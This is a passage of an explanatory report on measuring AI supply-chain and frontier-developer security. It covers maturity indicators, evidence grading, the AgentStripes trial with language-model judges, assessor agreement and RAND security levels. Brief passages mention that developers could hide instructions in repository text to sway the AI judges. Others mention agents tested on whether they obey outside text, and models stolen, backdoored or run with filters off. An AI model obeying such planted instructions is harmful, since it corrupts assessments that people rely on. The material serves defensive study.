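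The alliance lists items such as logs, configurations, registry entries and decision documents as evidence for its control objectives. For the reconciliation, an assessor could ask for the three lists, the mismatches staff found and a note of what they did about each. Records from one quarter would show only that somebody did the reconciliation once, so records from two quarters would be much better evidence.

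Every control objective comes with a sentence explaining why a company that meets it probably has the rest of that level's maturity too. Somebody could test this prediction by assessing a few dozen companies in full and checking whether those that reconcile their lists also have the other Level 2 practices. So far the choice of objectives depends on subject experts' judgement. The alliance received more than 600 public comments on the categories and level definitions, but it released the control objectives before any public review, as Mogull (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*. A company may also replace an objective with one of its own that represents the same level. That makes the model easier to use, but two companies at Level 3 may then have met different requirements. Because the indicators are only a sample, a company can also game an assessment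 by meeting them without doing the rest.

### Yes-or-no answers, ratios, times and scales

A yes-or-no answer is the quickest indicator to collect. In AIMA's lightweight assessment, an organisation reaches a level when it answers yes to every question up to that level, and earns a plus, as in "1+", if it also meets some of the next level's criteria. But a company that verifies only half its models could truthfully answer yes to "Do you verify your models?" Yes-or-no answers are better suited to things that have only two states, such as whether the deployment system rejects unsigned models.

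A coverage ratio, such as the share of models that are signed, distinguishes a company that signs half its models from one that signs them all. It also shows progress from one quarter to the next. Its main weakness, apart from the need for a complete list, is that every item counts the same. A company with twenty models could reach 95% by signing nineteen internal experiments but not the one model its customers use.

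Elapsed times show how quickly an organisation acts, but they are easy to misread. DIGIT's *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds* (2026) gives a duration. Zorz's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) instead reports a share. At 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of the open critical and high-severity flaws were at least 90 days old, according to data from the security company Detectify.

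The second figure can arise even when firms fix most flaws quickly. Suppose a company finds ten flaws on the first day of every month, fixes nine within a week and never fixes the tenth. By 31 December it has fixed 108 of 120 flaws. Twelve are still open, and ten of those (83%) are more than 90 days old. The company looks excellent if judged by the average time it took to fix flaws, but negligent if judged by the age of those still open, so a fair report needs both measures, with the number of flaws behind each.

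An anchored scale attaches a description to each score. In Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, an assessor scores 62 controls from 0 to 3 by inspecting specified files and records. These are the anchors for six that matter to a supply chain:

| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provenance | Untracked | Stated | Documented | Cryptographically signed |
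| Bill of materials | Absent | Manual | Automated | Automated and signed |
| Supplier checks | None | Questionnaires | Tracked | Periodic re-review |
| Version pinning | Floating | Partial | Pinned but not verified | Pinned and verified |
| Weight encryption | Plaintext | Ad hoc | In storage only | End to end, with a hardware security module |
| Asset inventory | None | Partial | Complete | Complete and maintained |

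Version pinning means fixing the exact version of each library so that new releases don't install automatically. For 40 minutes in March 2026, users of LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool, could download a release that attackers had tampered with. According to *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026), the AI data company Mercor installed it and later reported a breach. Pinning would have kept a company on its old version until somebody chose to update, when it could otherwise have installed the tampered release automatically.

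The anchors make scoring more consistent, but the scores only rank the levels. Moving a model's provenance score from 0 to 1 requires writing down where the model came from. Moving from 2 to 3 requires signing keys and a system to manage them, which could take months. An average of 1.5 over several controls therefore has no clear meaning. The anchor "partial" could also cover both a company that pins 5% of its libraries and one that pins 95%. A ratio would distinguish them. A low score is sometimes harmless, because a developer that publishes its weights has little reason to encrypt them.

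Huang and colleagues tried the framework on five open-source AI projects, using only files in their public repositories. They scored a control as 0, or missing, if they found no evidence of it there. Supplier reviews and incident drills rarely leave traces in a public repository, so a 0 may mean that the project doesn't do them or only that it doesn't publish them. Huang and colleagues accept that this scoring method understates how well organisations protect themselves.

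Their experiments also show how a set of indicators can stop distinguishing between projects. The framework combines the scores to rate how feasible each of 54 attack techniques is. Under the standard rules, which let some controls compensate for others, the number of techniques rated in the highest feasibility category ranged from 19 for KServe, a system for serving models, to all 54 for a small example project. Under a strict variant, in which the weakest relevant control decided the result, all 54 were in that category for every project, even after Huang and colleagues raised a group of controls to the top score. A weakest-link rule over many controls, some of which the assessor cannot observe, can give every organisation the worst rating and leave it no way to show improvement.

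### What makes a measure usable

NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) defines a measure narrowly, as a number that keeps its meaning outside the assessment. If 98% of a company's authorised accounts belong to current employees, that figure means the same to an outsider, whereas "Level 3" is only a label for a set of qualities. By this definition, ratios and elapsed times are measures, but maturity levels and scores on an anchored scale are not. Schroeder and colleagues still see a use for such scores where no measures exist.

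A usable measure should be accurate and precise, have a standard unit and refer to a fixed date. Different people should get the same value, as should one person repeating the measurement under the same conditions. The measure should also be relevant to the organisation's goals. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose priority is keeping a public website available. Its average number of port scans per day (attempts to find open entry points) could be accurate without helping with that goal.

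The guide separates four things that a measure can be about:

- implementation, or whether a control is in place
- effectiveness, or whether the control works
- efficiency, or how promptly it works
- impact, or what it does for the organisation's costs and mission

Most indicators in AI supply chain models measure implementation. The share of signed models, for instance, shows how widely a company uses signatures. Tampering tests like those Campbell recommends for SCAMM would measure effectiveness. Few organisations can start by measuring effectiveness, and Schroeder and colleagues recommend measuring implementation first because it records what exists.

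### Building an indicator: verified provenance

Take a company that runs about a hundred models and wants to know how many have a provenance record that it has checked. The guide includes a template for documenting a measure, which the company could fill in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Run only models whose origin the company can check |
| Measure | Percentage of deployed models with verified provenance |
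| Type | Implementation |
| Numerator | Deployed models that pass all three checks: the signature on the provenance record is valid, the hash in the record matches the file in use, and the record names the base model and the training data |
| Denominator | All models in use on the day of the count, with or without approval; each version counts once |
| Target | 80% within six months, 95% within a year |
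| Frequency | Monthly |
| Evidence and sources | Verification logs, the model register, cloud bills and network logs |
| Responsible people | The engineering team owns the data and the security team collects it |

The numerator is defined this way because the easiest mistake is to count any model that has a document attached. A genuine record can describe last month's version, so the hash has to match the file that is running now. The company cannot compute a hash for models it uses through a provider's API, because it never receives the file. Counting these models as failures would be correct but would hide any progress on the others. The company could report one percentage for models it hosts and another for models it uses through an API, much as AISMM separates deployment types.

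How often an organisation should measure depends on how fast its models change. A company that replaces models every few weeks would learn little from an annual figure. OWASP SAMM's *Navigating the AI Frontier* uses the term "maturity inflation" for the resulting error, in which a company whose developers use AI to produce ten times as much software may still be quoting a score from when its codebase was much smaller. Schroeder and colleagues also recommend that, where the organisation is large enough, different people collect and own the data, to avoid a conflict of interest.

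The hardest part is the denominator. Suppose the company's register lists 100 models, and 90 of them pass. The company reports 90%. But if its staff actually use 200 models, the true figure is 45%, because nobody has verified a model that nobody knew about. With $V$ for the verified models, $K$ for the known ones and $N$ for all those in use,

$$\frac{V}{N} = \frac{V}{K} \times \frac{K}{N} = 0.90 \times 0.50 = 0.45$$

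The reported percentage is accurate only if the inventory is complete. If the security team finds 50 of the missing models, the percentage falls from 90% to 60%, although the company is no less secure. A manager who judges the team by the percentage alone therefore gives the team a reason to stop looking. The company should report how complete its inventory is alongside the percentage.

A company can estimate how many models are missing from its register if it has a second source. If a search of network logs finds 80 models and only 40 of them are on the register, the register probably contains about half of all the models in use, provided the two sources are independent. A register of 100 models then implies a total of about 200, even though the two sources together list only 140. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up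 in a second catch. In practice, the sources are rarely independent. A large, official model is likely to appear in both, which makes the register look more complete than it is, so the real total is probably higher than the estimate.

Surveys suggest that incomplete inventories are common. The security company Manifest Cyber reports in *Beyond the Black Box* that 63% of organisations had unauthorised use of AI models and datasets. Cycode cites survey data in which 90% of organisations claimed to have visibility of their AI, while 59% confirmed or suspected that staff were using AI without approval. Both companies sell tools for finding such use, and the figures are self-reported. But the contradiction in the second survey does not depend on the exact figures, because at least 49% of the organisations must have given both answers if they all answered both questions.

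### Measuring from outside

A customer can scan a supplier's public systems, even though it usually can't count the supplier's models. On 10 November, the rating company Black Kite (2026) reported that it had scanned 18,160 AI suppliers this way and flagged at least one critical unpatched vulnerability at 34.2% of them, or about 6,200 companies.

Black Kite obtained this figure by working out which version of a program a system runs and looking that version up in a list of known critical flaws. It doesn't test whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. A supplier may have repaired the old version without changing its number, and Black Kite cannot detect that from outside. Ferhat Dikbiyik, its head of research, told Hinton that a finding is "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

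Black Kite went further for one flaw, Rapid Reset, which lets an attacker overload a server only if a web protocol called HTTP/2 is switched on. Version matching flagged 2,902 companies, and Black Kite then tested for the protocol directly. It confirmed 963 as exposed and found the protocol switched off at 1,059. It could not check the other 880, which were behind content delivery networks. So between 33% and 64% of the original flags were correct, which shows that version matching can considerably overstate exposure. Dikbiyik called this "the stricter case" and described no similar test for the other flaws, so the result doesn't justify reducing the 34.2% by the same proportion.

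An outside scan covers only systems that face the internet, so a supplier can appear secure while its engineers train on poisoned data, share passwords or install unverified models. The scan cannot show whether the supplier signs its models, keeps provenance records or has a plan for a break-in. It is also unlikely to catch a malicious package that is available for only 40 minutes. It can assess almost nothing in SCAMM, and it cannot assess most of AISMM's categories.

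Black Kite sells ratings based on such scans, and its report recommends continuous monitoring of suppliers, which it also sells. Some insurers refuse to cover companies below a certain Black Kite score, according to Dikbiyik. The company therefore benefits when the problem looks large, although it published the results of the Rapid Reset test and counted only the confirmed cases. But scanning needs no cooperation from the supplier, and it treats 18,160 companies in the same way, which no set of self-assessments could.

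Comparisons between suppliers still need a suitable denominator. Black Kite found employee logins in records stolen by malware at 1.7% of companies with ten or fewer employees, and at 47.3% of those with 251 to 1,000. Larger companies have more computers to infect, so the gap may reflect size rather than security, and Black Kite has not calculated a rate per employee. If the small companies have five employees on average, 1.7% corresponds to about one affected employee in 290. At that rate, about 82% of companies with 500 employees would have at least one stolen login. Black Kite found a much lower share, so the larger companies may be doing better per employee.

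## What counts as evidence, and do assessors agree?

Most of what a maturity model grades happens inside a company, where an outside scan cannot reach. To find out whether the company's deployment system rejects unsigned models, one assessor could ask the head of engineering, while another could try to deploy unsigned models and see that every attempt fails. If both record a 3 on a scale of 0 to 3, readers cannot tell from the score how much to trust it.

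It is better to record the quality of a practice separately from the evidence for it than to lower the score when the evidence is weak. If weak evidence lowers the score, a company with excellent practices and no records might get a 2, and so might a company with thorough records of a mediocre practice, even though the first needs to keep records and the second needs to improve the practice. The Common Criteria make a similar separation for products, with assurance levels that grade how rigorously a laboratory checked a product, whatever security functions its maker claims.

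### From a statement to an independent test

Here are five kinds of evidence that a company deploys only signed models, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The head of engineering says the system rejects unsigned models | Somebody responsible believes the check exists | Whether it does |
| Document | A written deployment policy | The company has adopted the rule | Whether anyone follows it |
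| Configuration | The settings of the deployment system | The check is switched on now | Whether it was on last month, and whether it works |
| Log | Six months of deployment records | The check ran and rejected particular files | Whether it would catch a forged signature, and whether engineers deployed models some other way |
| Independent test | An outsider tries to deploy unsigned and tampered models | The check stopped those attempts | Other kinds of attempt, and other days |

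The order is not strict. An assessor learns more from a one-day test combined with a log covering six months than from the test alone. For some questions, the document is the best evidence. For example, an assessor can establish whether the company's contracts oblige its suppliers to disclose their training data by reading the contracts. Who collected the evidence also matters. A settings file that an engineer exported for the assessor may be out of date or edited, so reading the settings directly from the system is safer.

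### A cap for undocumented claims

The simplest way to make a score depend on evidence is to cap it when a company has none. *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS Institute, is a 15-question self-assessment that takes about ten minutes. Its questions fall under three pillars: protecting AI systems, using AI for security work, and governance. Respondents score themselves from 0 to 5 on each question, but no higher than 2 if they cannot point to a document, policy or metric.

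On the supply chain question, a score of 2 means the company makes occasional manual checks of the models and services it uses. A 3 requires a verification process with documented vendor assessments, a 4 requires automated model scanning during procurement and deployment, and a 5 requires continuous validation. A company that scans every model automatically but keeps no documentation would therefore score 2.

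The cap is easy to apply and should prevent the most careless overstatement. But respondents can lift it with a policy that nobody follows as well as with a year of logs. They also decide for themselves whether their evidence is good enough, and they have well under a minute for each question.

SANS then combines the pillars into a weighted average. By default, protection and governance count for 35% each and the use of AI for 30% (Cochran, 2026, *SANS AI Security Maturity Model eBook*). Two further rules cap the overall stage at one above the governance pillar and one above the lowest pillar. The governance cap is redundant, because the lowest pillar can never be higher than governance. A company that scores 4 for protection, 4 for the use of AI and 1 for governance averages 2.95, but the rules hold it at Stage 2. The weakest-link rule is stricter and would put the company at Stage 1.

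### AgentStripes

AgentStripes, a model that Naik and colleagues published in October 2026, grades the evidence itself. It gives each release of an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks) between 0 and 7 stripes. It does not grade organisations, but its developers measured how often repeated assessments give the same level and published the results, including the bad ones.

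An assessment covers 40 capabilities in 12 areas. One is that a run of the agent cannot continue without limit, and another is that the developers have pinned its dependencies. Each capability gets a rating of 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong), and a separate grade for the evidence behind that rating:

| Grade | Where the evidence comes from | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nobody could assess the capability | 0.00 |
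| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published set of tests that anyone can run again | 0.95 |
| E5a | Tests in the assessor's own sandbox | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by a third party independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

Three capabilities, including pinned dependencies, earn 0.90 for code evidence because no run could demonstrate them better than the files do.

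The two grades come back together in the score. A capability with rating $r_i$ and evidence credit $e_i$ contributes

$$c_i = \frac{r_i}{3}\, e_i$$

and the total score $S$, from 0 to 100, is the average of these contributions, with weights of 3, 2 or 1 according to how much harm a weakness could do. Every 12.5 points earn one stripe. A strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation contributes 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one that the assessor found in the code (0.47). Naik and colleagues therefore report the ratings and the evidence grades alongside the score.

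A high score is not enough to reach a level, because each level also has minimum requirements, which Naik and colleagues call gates:

| Stripes | Name | Minimum score | What the gates add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not demonstrated | 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Assessable | 12.5 | At least a 1 for four basics: a documented purpose, instructions for running the agent, clear tool descriptions and protected secrets |
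| 2 | Safeguarded as built | 25 | At least a 2 for six safety capabilities, such as limits on runs and control over actions with real consequences |
| 3 and 4 | Demonstrated; Demonstrated, broad | 37.5 and 50 | Evidence of the safety behaviours from the developer's runs (E3) |
| 5 and 6 | Reproducible; Reproducible, broad | 62.5 and 75 | Evidence from tests that anyone can run again (E4) or from the assessor's sandbox (E5a) |
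| 7 | Independently tested | 87.5 | Evidence from independent tests (E5b) |

Evidence from runs has to meet a specification. For instance, to show that an agent treats outside text as data and does not obey it, a tester has to run at least twenty attacks the developer has not seen, each at least five times. The agent has to pass every time.

The requirements are much weaker below three stripes. The first two gates depend only on the ratings, so a release can in principle reach "Safeguarded as built" on its documentation alone. Naik and colleagues plan to require code evidence for every gate capability except the documented purpose. When they applied that rule to their trial results, 12 of the 30 levels fell.

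### The trial on 30 repositories

For the trial, Naik and colleagues chose 30 popular public repositories of agents written mainly in Python. Fixed tools searched the files for problems such as exposed passwords and unpinned libraries. Three language-model judges then rated the capabilities from a dossier of at most 90,000 characters, which typically held 11 of an agent's more than 130 files. Judges had to support their ratings with quotations and abstain if the relevant code might be in a file they hadn't seen. A capability needed at least two accepted ratings to receive a score, which was the median.

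Nobody ran the agents, so none could exceed two stripes. Of the 18 that received a level, 17 got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 remained undetermined, nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. Wherever the judges left a gate capability unrated, the material they lacked was in the repository but not in the dossier. In three cases it was in the introductory file, past a 6,000-character limit. The 12 undetermined results therefore reflect gaps in the dossiers and provide little information about the agents.

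To measure reliability, Naik and colleagues had new panels of three judges repeat the work. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases with the same result, but two panels that give almost everything one stripe will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each panel uses each level. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Given the same dossiers, the new panel agreed with the earlier one on the level of 27 of the 30 repositories. The share expected by chance was about 52%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.79.

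Naik and colleagues also compared panels that had worked from different versions of the dossier for 22 repositories. The panels assigned the same level to only 11 of them, and kappa was 0.09, about what chance would produce. Both samples are small, but the 95% intervals for the first kappa (0.52 to 1.00) and the second (−0.24 to 0.42) do not overlap.

Using different dossiers only slightly reduced agreement on individual ratings. When both panels rated a capability, they gave it the same rating 84% of the time with different dossiers, compared with 91% with the same ones. But the files in a dossier also affected which capabilities went unrated, and one unrated gate capability can change the level.

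Whoever selects the evidence partly decides the maturity level. A company that chooses which team the assessor interviews, or which ten of its hundred models the assessor examines, can influence the result without saying anything untrue. It would be safer for the assessor to draw the sample from the full list of teams or models, under a rule both sides agreed beforehand, and to be free to ask for whatever is missing.

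An assessment report should also distinguish evidence the assessor never saw from evidence the assessor looked for and could not find. Huang and colleagues gave a 0 in both cases when they scored open-source projects. AgentStripes gives a range when the judges can't check a requirement, and its next version will count a safeguard as missing only if tools that read every file fail to find it.

### How far to trust the judges and the rules

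The 27 matches show that the judges were consistent, but not that their ratings were correct. All the judges were Anthropic's Claude models, so they may share the same mistakes. No human rated the repositories for comparison. A program confirmed that 99% of the first panel's quotations were in the files, but nobody has checked whether the quotations support the ratings. The judges also read text that the agents' developers wrote, and a developer could hide instructions to the judges in it. Naik and colleagues have not yet tested whether that would work.

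Agreement also varied between capabilities. The judges' Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for any number of raters, was 0.85 over all capabilities. It was only 0.22 for whether the agent reports its failures and 0.37 for whether it keeps untrusted input separate. Both are safety capabilities that count towards the safety gate, and Naik and colleagues treat anything with an alpha below 0.667 as experimental.

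A more serious limit is that AgentStripes' rules were revised after its developers had seen the results for these same repositories. Under the earlier rules, no repository had zero stripes, 26 had one and four had two. Under the revised rules, nine have zero, 20 have one and one has two, counting each undetermined result at the lower end of its range. Most of the change came from a new rule for unrated gate capabilities. That rule is sensible, but measuring how well the revised model performs requires a fresh sample of repositories.

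The thresholds need the same scrutiny. In 2,000 random variations of the weights, evidence credits and other scoring settings, at most one of the 30 levels changed, but lowering the safety gate's requirement from 2 to 1 changed 13. The developers set that threshold by their own judgement, and no data yet link it to harm.

### When people do the assessing

The best data on human assessors come from the 1990s, when researchers in the SPICE project tested a draft of ISO/IEC 15504, the forerunner of the 33020 standard, in real companies. El Emam, Briand and Smith's *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes* (1996) studied an assessment at a British aircraft manufacturer. Pairs of assessors, one from inside the company and one from outside, attended the same interviews about 15 processes. Each assessor then rated the practices in a process as not, partially, largely or fully adequate before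 the two conferred.

The pairs agreed perfectly on four of the 15 processes. Nine processes met the minimum set by El Emam and colleagues, a kappa above 0.4. One of the six that failed did so even though the assessors gave the same rating 94% of the time, because kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly all the ratings are identical. In two others, the disagreements had no pattern.

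In the remaining three cases, one assessor was consistently harsher. A senior manager rated one process much lower than the external assessor did, so the harsher assessor was not always the outsider. In another case, the internal assessor defended a higher rating with inside information, some of which the interviewees had not mentioned.

Part of the disagreement came from the rating scale. When El Emam and colleagues merged the four ratings into two, agreement improved substantially for five processes. The 33020 standard still has four ratings, so its assessors probably also have trouble telling "largely" from "fully". A scale with fewer ratings would be more reliable but would show less of an organisation's progress.

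*Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) pooled four such studies, covering 70 assessed processes from 19 projects in seven European organisations. The median kappa was 0.62, with a quarter of the values below about 0.44 and a quarter above about 0.78. El Emam recommends a kappa of at least 0.63, and about half of the values fell short of that. The paper excludes one result with an extremely biased assessor as an outlier, so actual agreement was slightly worse. But these were single assessors, and teams that discuss their ratings would probably be more consistent.

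All of these assessors had seen the same evidence. El Emam distinguishes agreement on shared evidence from agreement between whole assessments, in which each team would hold its own interviews and ask for its own documents. The trials did not measure the second kind, because second interviews cost a lot and the staff might have learned from the first ones what to say. A buyer who compares two suppliers relies on agreement between whole assessments, which the AgentStripes trial suggests could be much lower. People may do better than the language-model judges did, since they can ask a follow-up question when something is missing.

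These figures are for software processes under one draft standard, and may not apply to CMMI or to the new AI security models. In 1996 El Emam and colleagues knew of no systematic study of assessor agreement outside the SPICE trials. Thirty years later, Naik and colleagues examined a range of maturity, readiness and governance models for agents and found none that reported assessor agreement on its own levels.

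### Self-assessment and third-party assessment

Self-assessment is much cheaper. A manager can finish the SANS questions in ten minutes. At the aircraft manufacturer, three external and five internal assessors took two and a half days to rate 15 processes in one department. A company can afford to assess itself every quarter but would rarely pay outsiders to do it that often.

Organisations tend to be generous when they assess themselves. The government of New South Wales requires its agencies to grade themselves against a cyber security policy. iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds* reports that when the state's auditor examined nine agencies, every one had overstated its maturity on at least one of 20 requirements. Seven could not support their ratings for the Essential Eight, a set of basic safeguards such as installing software updates.

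Australia's federal auditor has found similar errors. Three agencies claimed to have fully implemented one or more of four mandatory controls, but two of them, including the prime minister's department, were wrong about one, according to iTnews' *Prime Minister's department among agencies to fail cyber security audit*. The auditor has complained of a "persistent optimism bias", as reported in iTnews' *Gov should seek 'external assurance' of cyber security maturity*.

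These findings show the direction of the error better than its size. An agency that overstated one requirement may have been right about the other 19, and a rating without evidence may still be correct. In a 2017–18 audit, the federal auditor, ANAO, found that two of three agencies had assessed themselves accurately. It also warned that flaws in the Essential Eight maturity model could lead agencies to overstate their compliance without meaning to.

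A company that assesses itself to find its weaknesses has little reason to exaggerate its maturity level, but it has a strong reason once a customer or regulator asks for that level. An outside assessor has no such stake in the score, but a strict one may lose business if the assessed company pays for the assessment and can choose another assessor next year. State auditors and customers who do the assessment themselves don't have this problem.

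Insiders know which procedures people ignore, and they can look at training data and model weights that an AI company might refuse to show outsiders. An outsider depends on what the company provides, so an independent assessment based on a few chosen documents can be worse evidence than a self-assessment based on tests. The department that runs the Australian parliament's computer network had limited evidence for its earlier self-assessments but tested its controls for the 2024–25 one, according to IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*.

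The two approaches also work well together. Under the AgentStripes rules, a developer may submit its own runs as evidence, and the assessor repeats a random sample of them where possible. Runs that fail the check count only as documentation. A company could likewise assess all its practices itself and have an outsider test a few without telling it in advance which ones. That would cost far less than a full external assessment, and the company would risk getting caught if it exaggerated. Many organisations have less checking than this. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Cyber security insights 2025* (2025) reports that 59% of the agencies that reported on their compliance for 2024 had no independent assurance of what they reported.

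## How is the security of frontier AI developers graded?

The best-known scale for frontier developers, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, grades a company's security by which attackers it could probably withstand. The scale ranks attackers in five classes from weakest to strongest, and a company is at level 3 if it could probably withstand the third class. A maturity level, by contrast, describes how well an organisation runs its security, but not which attackers that security would stop.

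### RAND's five security levels

The scale comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024), whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* deals with theft. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. RAND sorts attacks by the staff, time and money behind them, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

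| Level | Attacks it should stop | Comparable effort | Some of the recommended measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login; a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews; checks on suppliers |
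| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy; an insider threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
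| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to decide which security measures belong at each level. It listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and used the experts' views to rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. It then assigned each measure against a particular attack to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the attacks are feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker, so a company that plans only for criminals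 may never consider them.

Each RAND security level has a goal, which is to withstand a given type of attacker, and a benchmark, which is a list of measures. RAND offers the benchmarks as a starting point, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company could adopt every SL3 measure and still lose its model weights to a crime syndicate. It could also claim to meet the SL3 goal with different measures, but RAND provides no scoring rule for checking that claim.

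The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The highest levels have the least evidence behind them, as in the original CMM.

The definitions are also weaker than they sound. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but it may face several. If ten independent operations target it and it has a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

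### Good processes and a capable attacker

Suppose a developer installs every critical software update within three days and checks every month who can access its model weights. It measures both processes and has improved them for years, so each might reach capability level 4 or 5 under ISO/IEC 33020. But several hundred researchers can read the weights, which are on servers connected to the internet.

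An intelligence agency knows of a flaw in the server software that the software's maker has not discovered. No update exists, so the three-day record doesn't help. The last monthly review correctly approved a researcher's access, and the agency uses the flaw to take over that researcher's account and copy the weights. The company's processes all worked as designed but could not stop this attacker.

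RAND's higher security levels change the design of the system, for example by using hardware to limit outgoing data. At one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and how much they would disrupt legitimate use. RAND also lists US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It did not assess the maturity of their processes, so these cases show only that heavy investment is not enough.

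Even on an attacker-based scale, security depends on mature processes, because an isolated network is of little use if engineers connect their laptops to it whenever something breaks. RAND's benchmarks for access control use the US cybersecurity agency's Zero Trust Maturity Model. A company needs to be at the "Traditional" stage for SL1 and at "Optimal", the top stage, by SL4.

### What the levels leave out

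RAND's scale covers little besides the theft of model weights. It excludes poisoned training data, tampering and misuse through the developer's own products, so a company at SL4 could still release a model with a backdoor. In an incident that came to light in April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw and used its models for unauthorised purposes. One of the models was the powerful Mythos Preview, which ran without its blocking filters for biological topics, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights, so the incident would not count as a security failure under RAND's definition.

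Research ideas need a separate grade, too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Limits on outgoing data do little to protect an idea that a researcher can explain in conversation. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so anyone who quotes a level needs to say which asset it applies to.

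The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI companies, is turning the top level into a full standard with a wider scope. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), also covers sabotage and treats outside training data much like hardware from a supplier, because both can carry an attack. New data would wait in an isolated area until software and people had checked it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing method reliably detects data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which means starting now on buildings and hardware that take years to plan.

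Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes how AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-backed operations and individuals. RAND defines its classes by the capability of the operation, so its definitions still apply, but an attack that once took ten professionals may now be within reach of one person with a good model. A company that planned for SL2 because no crime syndicate was interested in it may now need SL3, even though its systems and enemies are the same. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led RAND's original study, gives the growing power of weaker attackers as one reason for a national effort to reach the top level.

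### What Google and Anthropic commit to

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) refers directly to RAND's levels and recommends a security level for each dangerous capability a model might acquire. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, it recommends "2+", which is level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research and level 4 for one that can fully automate it.

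Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures. It accepts that states may want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but judges that higher security would slow innovation too much to be worthwhile. Google may also accept less than the recommended level if its security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google's framework recommends security levels but does not state which level the company has reached.

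Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry. In the July version, Anthropic argues that it cannot commit to such measures on its own, because a careful company that paused would let less careful ones take the lead. For its own models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections called ASL-3.

Anthropic's ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but it promises less protection against insiders, whom RAND's experts considered one of the most serious risks. Both standards cover organised criminals. SL3 also covers insiders with a great deal of access, such as a senior researcher, while Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 in May 2025. When Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections, it reported that they included limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve sensitive actions.

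Google and Anthropic recommend roughly SL4 for fully automated AI research, whereas the SL5 Task Force (Thiergart and colleagues) gives such research as a primary reason for SL5. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers this automation plausible as soon as early 2027, well before the Task Force's target date. It also doubts that isolated networks, which SL5 requires, are feasible within one to two years. By July 2027 it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. The same page describes security as depending on the weakest link, which implies that the unfinished improvements matter most.

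Outsiders can check little about these developers' security. Google's framework mentions penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, but reports no results. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework, criticises its reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic publishes risk reports and asks outsiders to review parts of them. METR, an evaluation organisation, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. The review assessed the effects of automation and was not a security audit.

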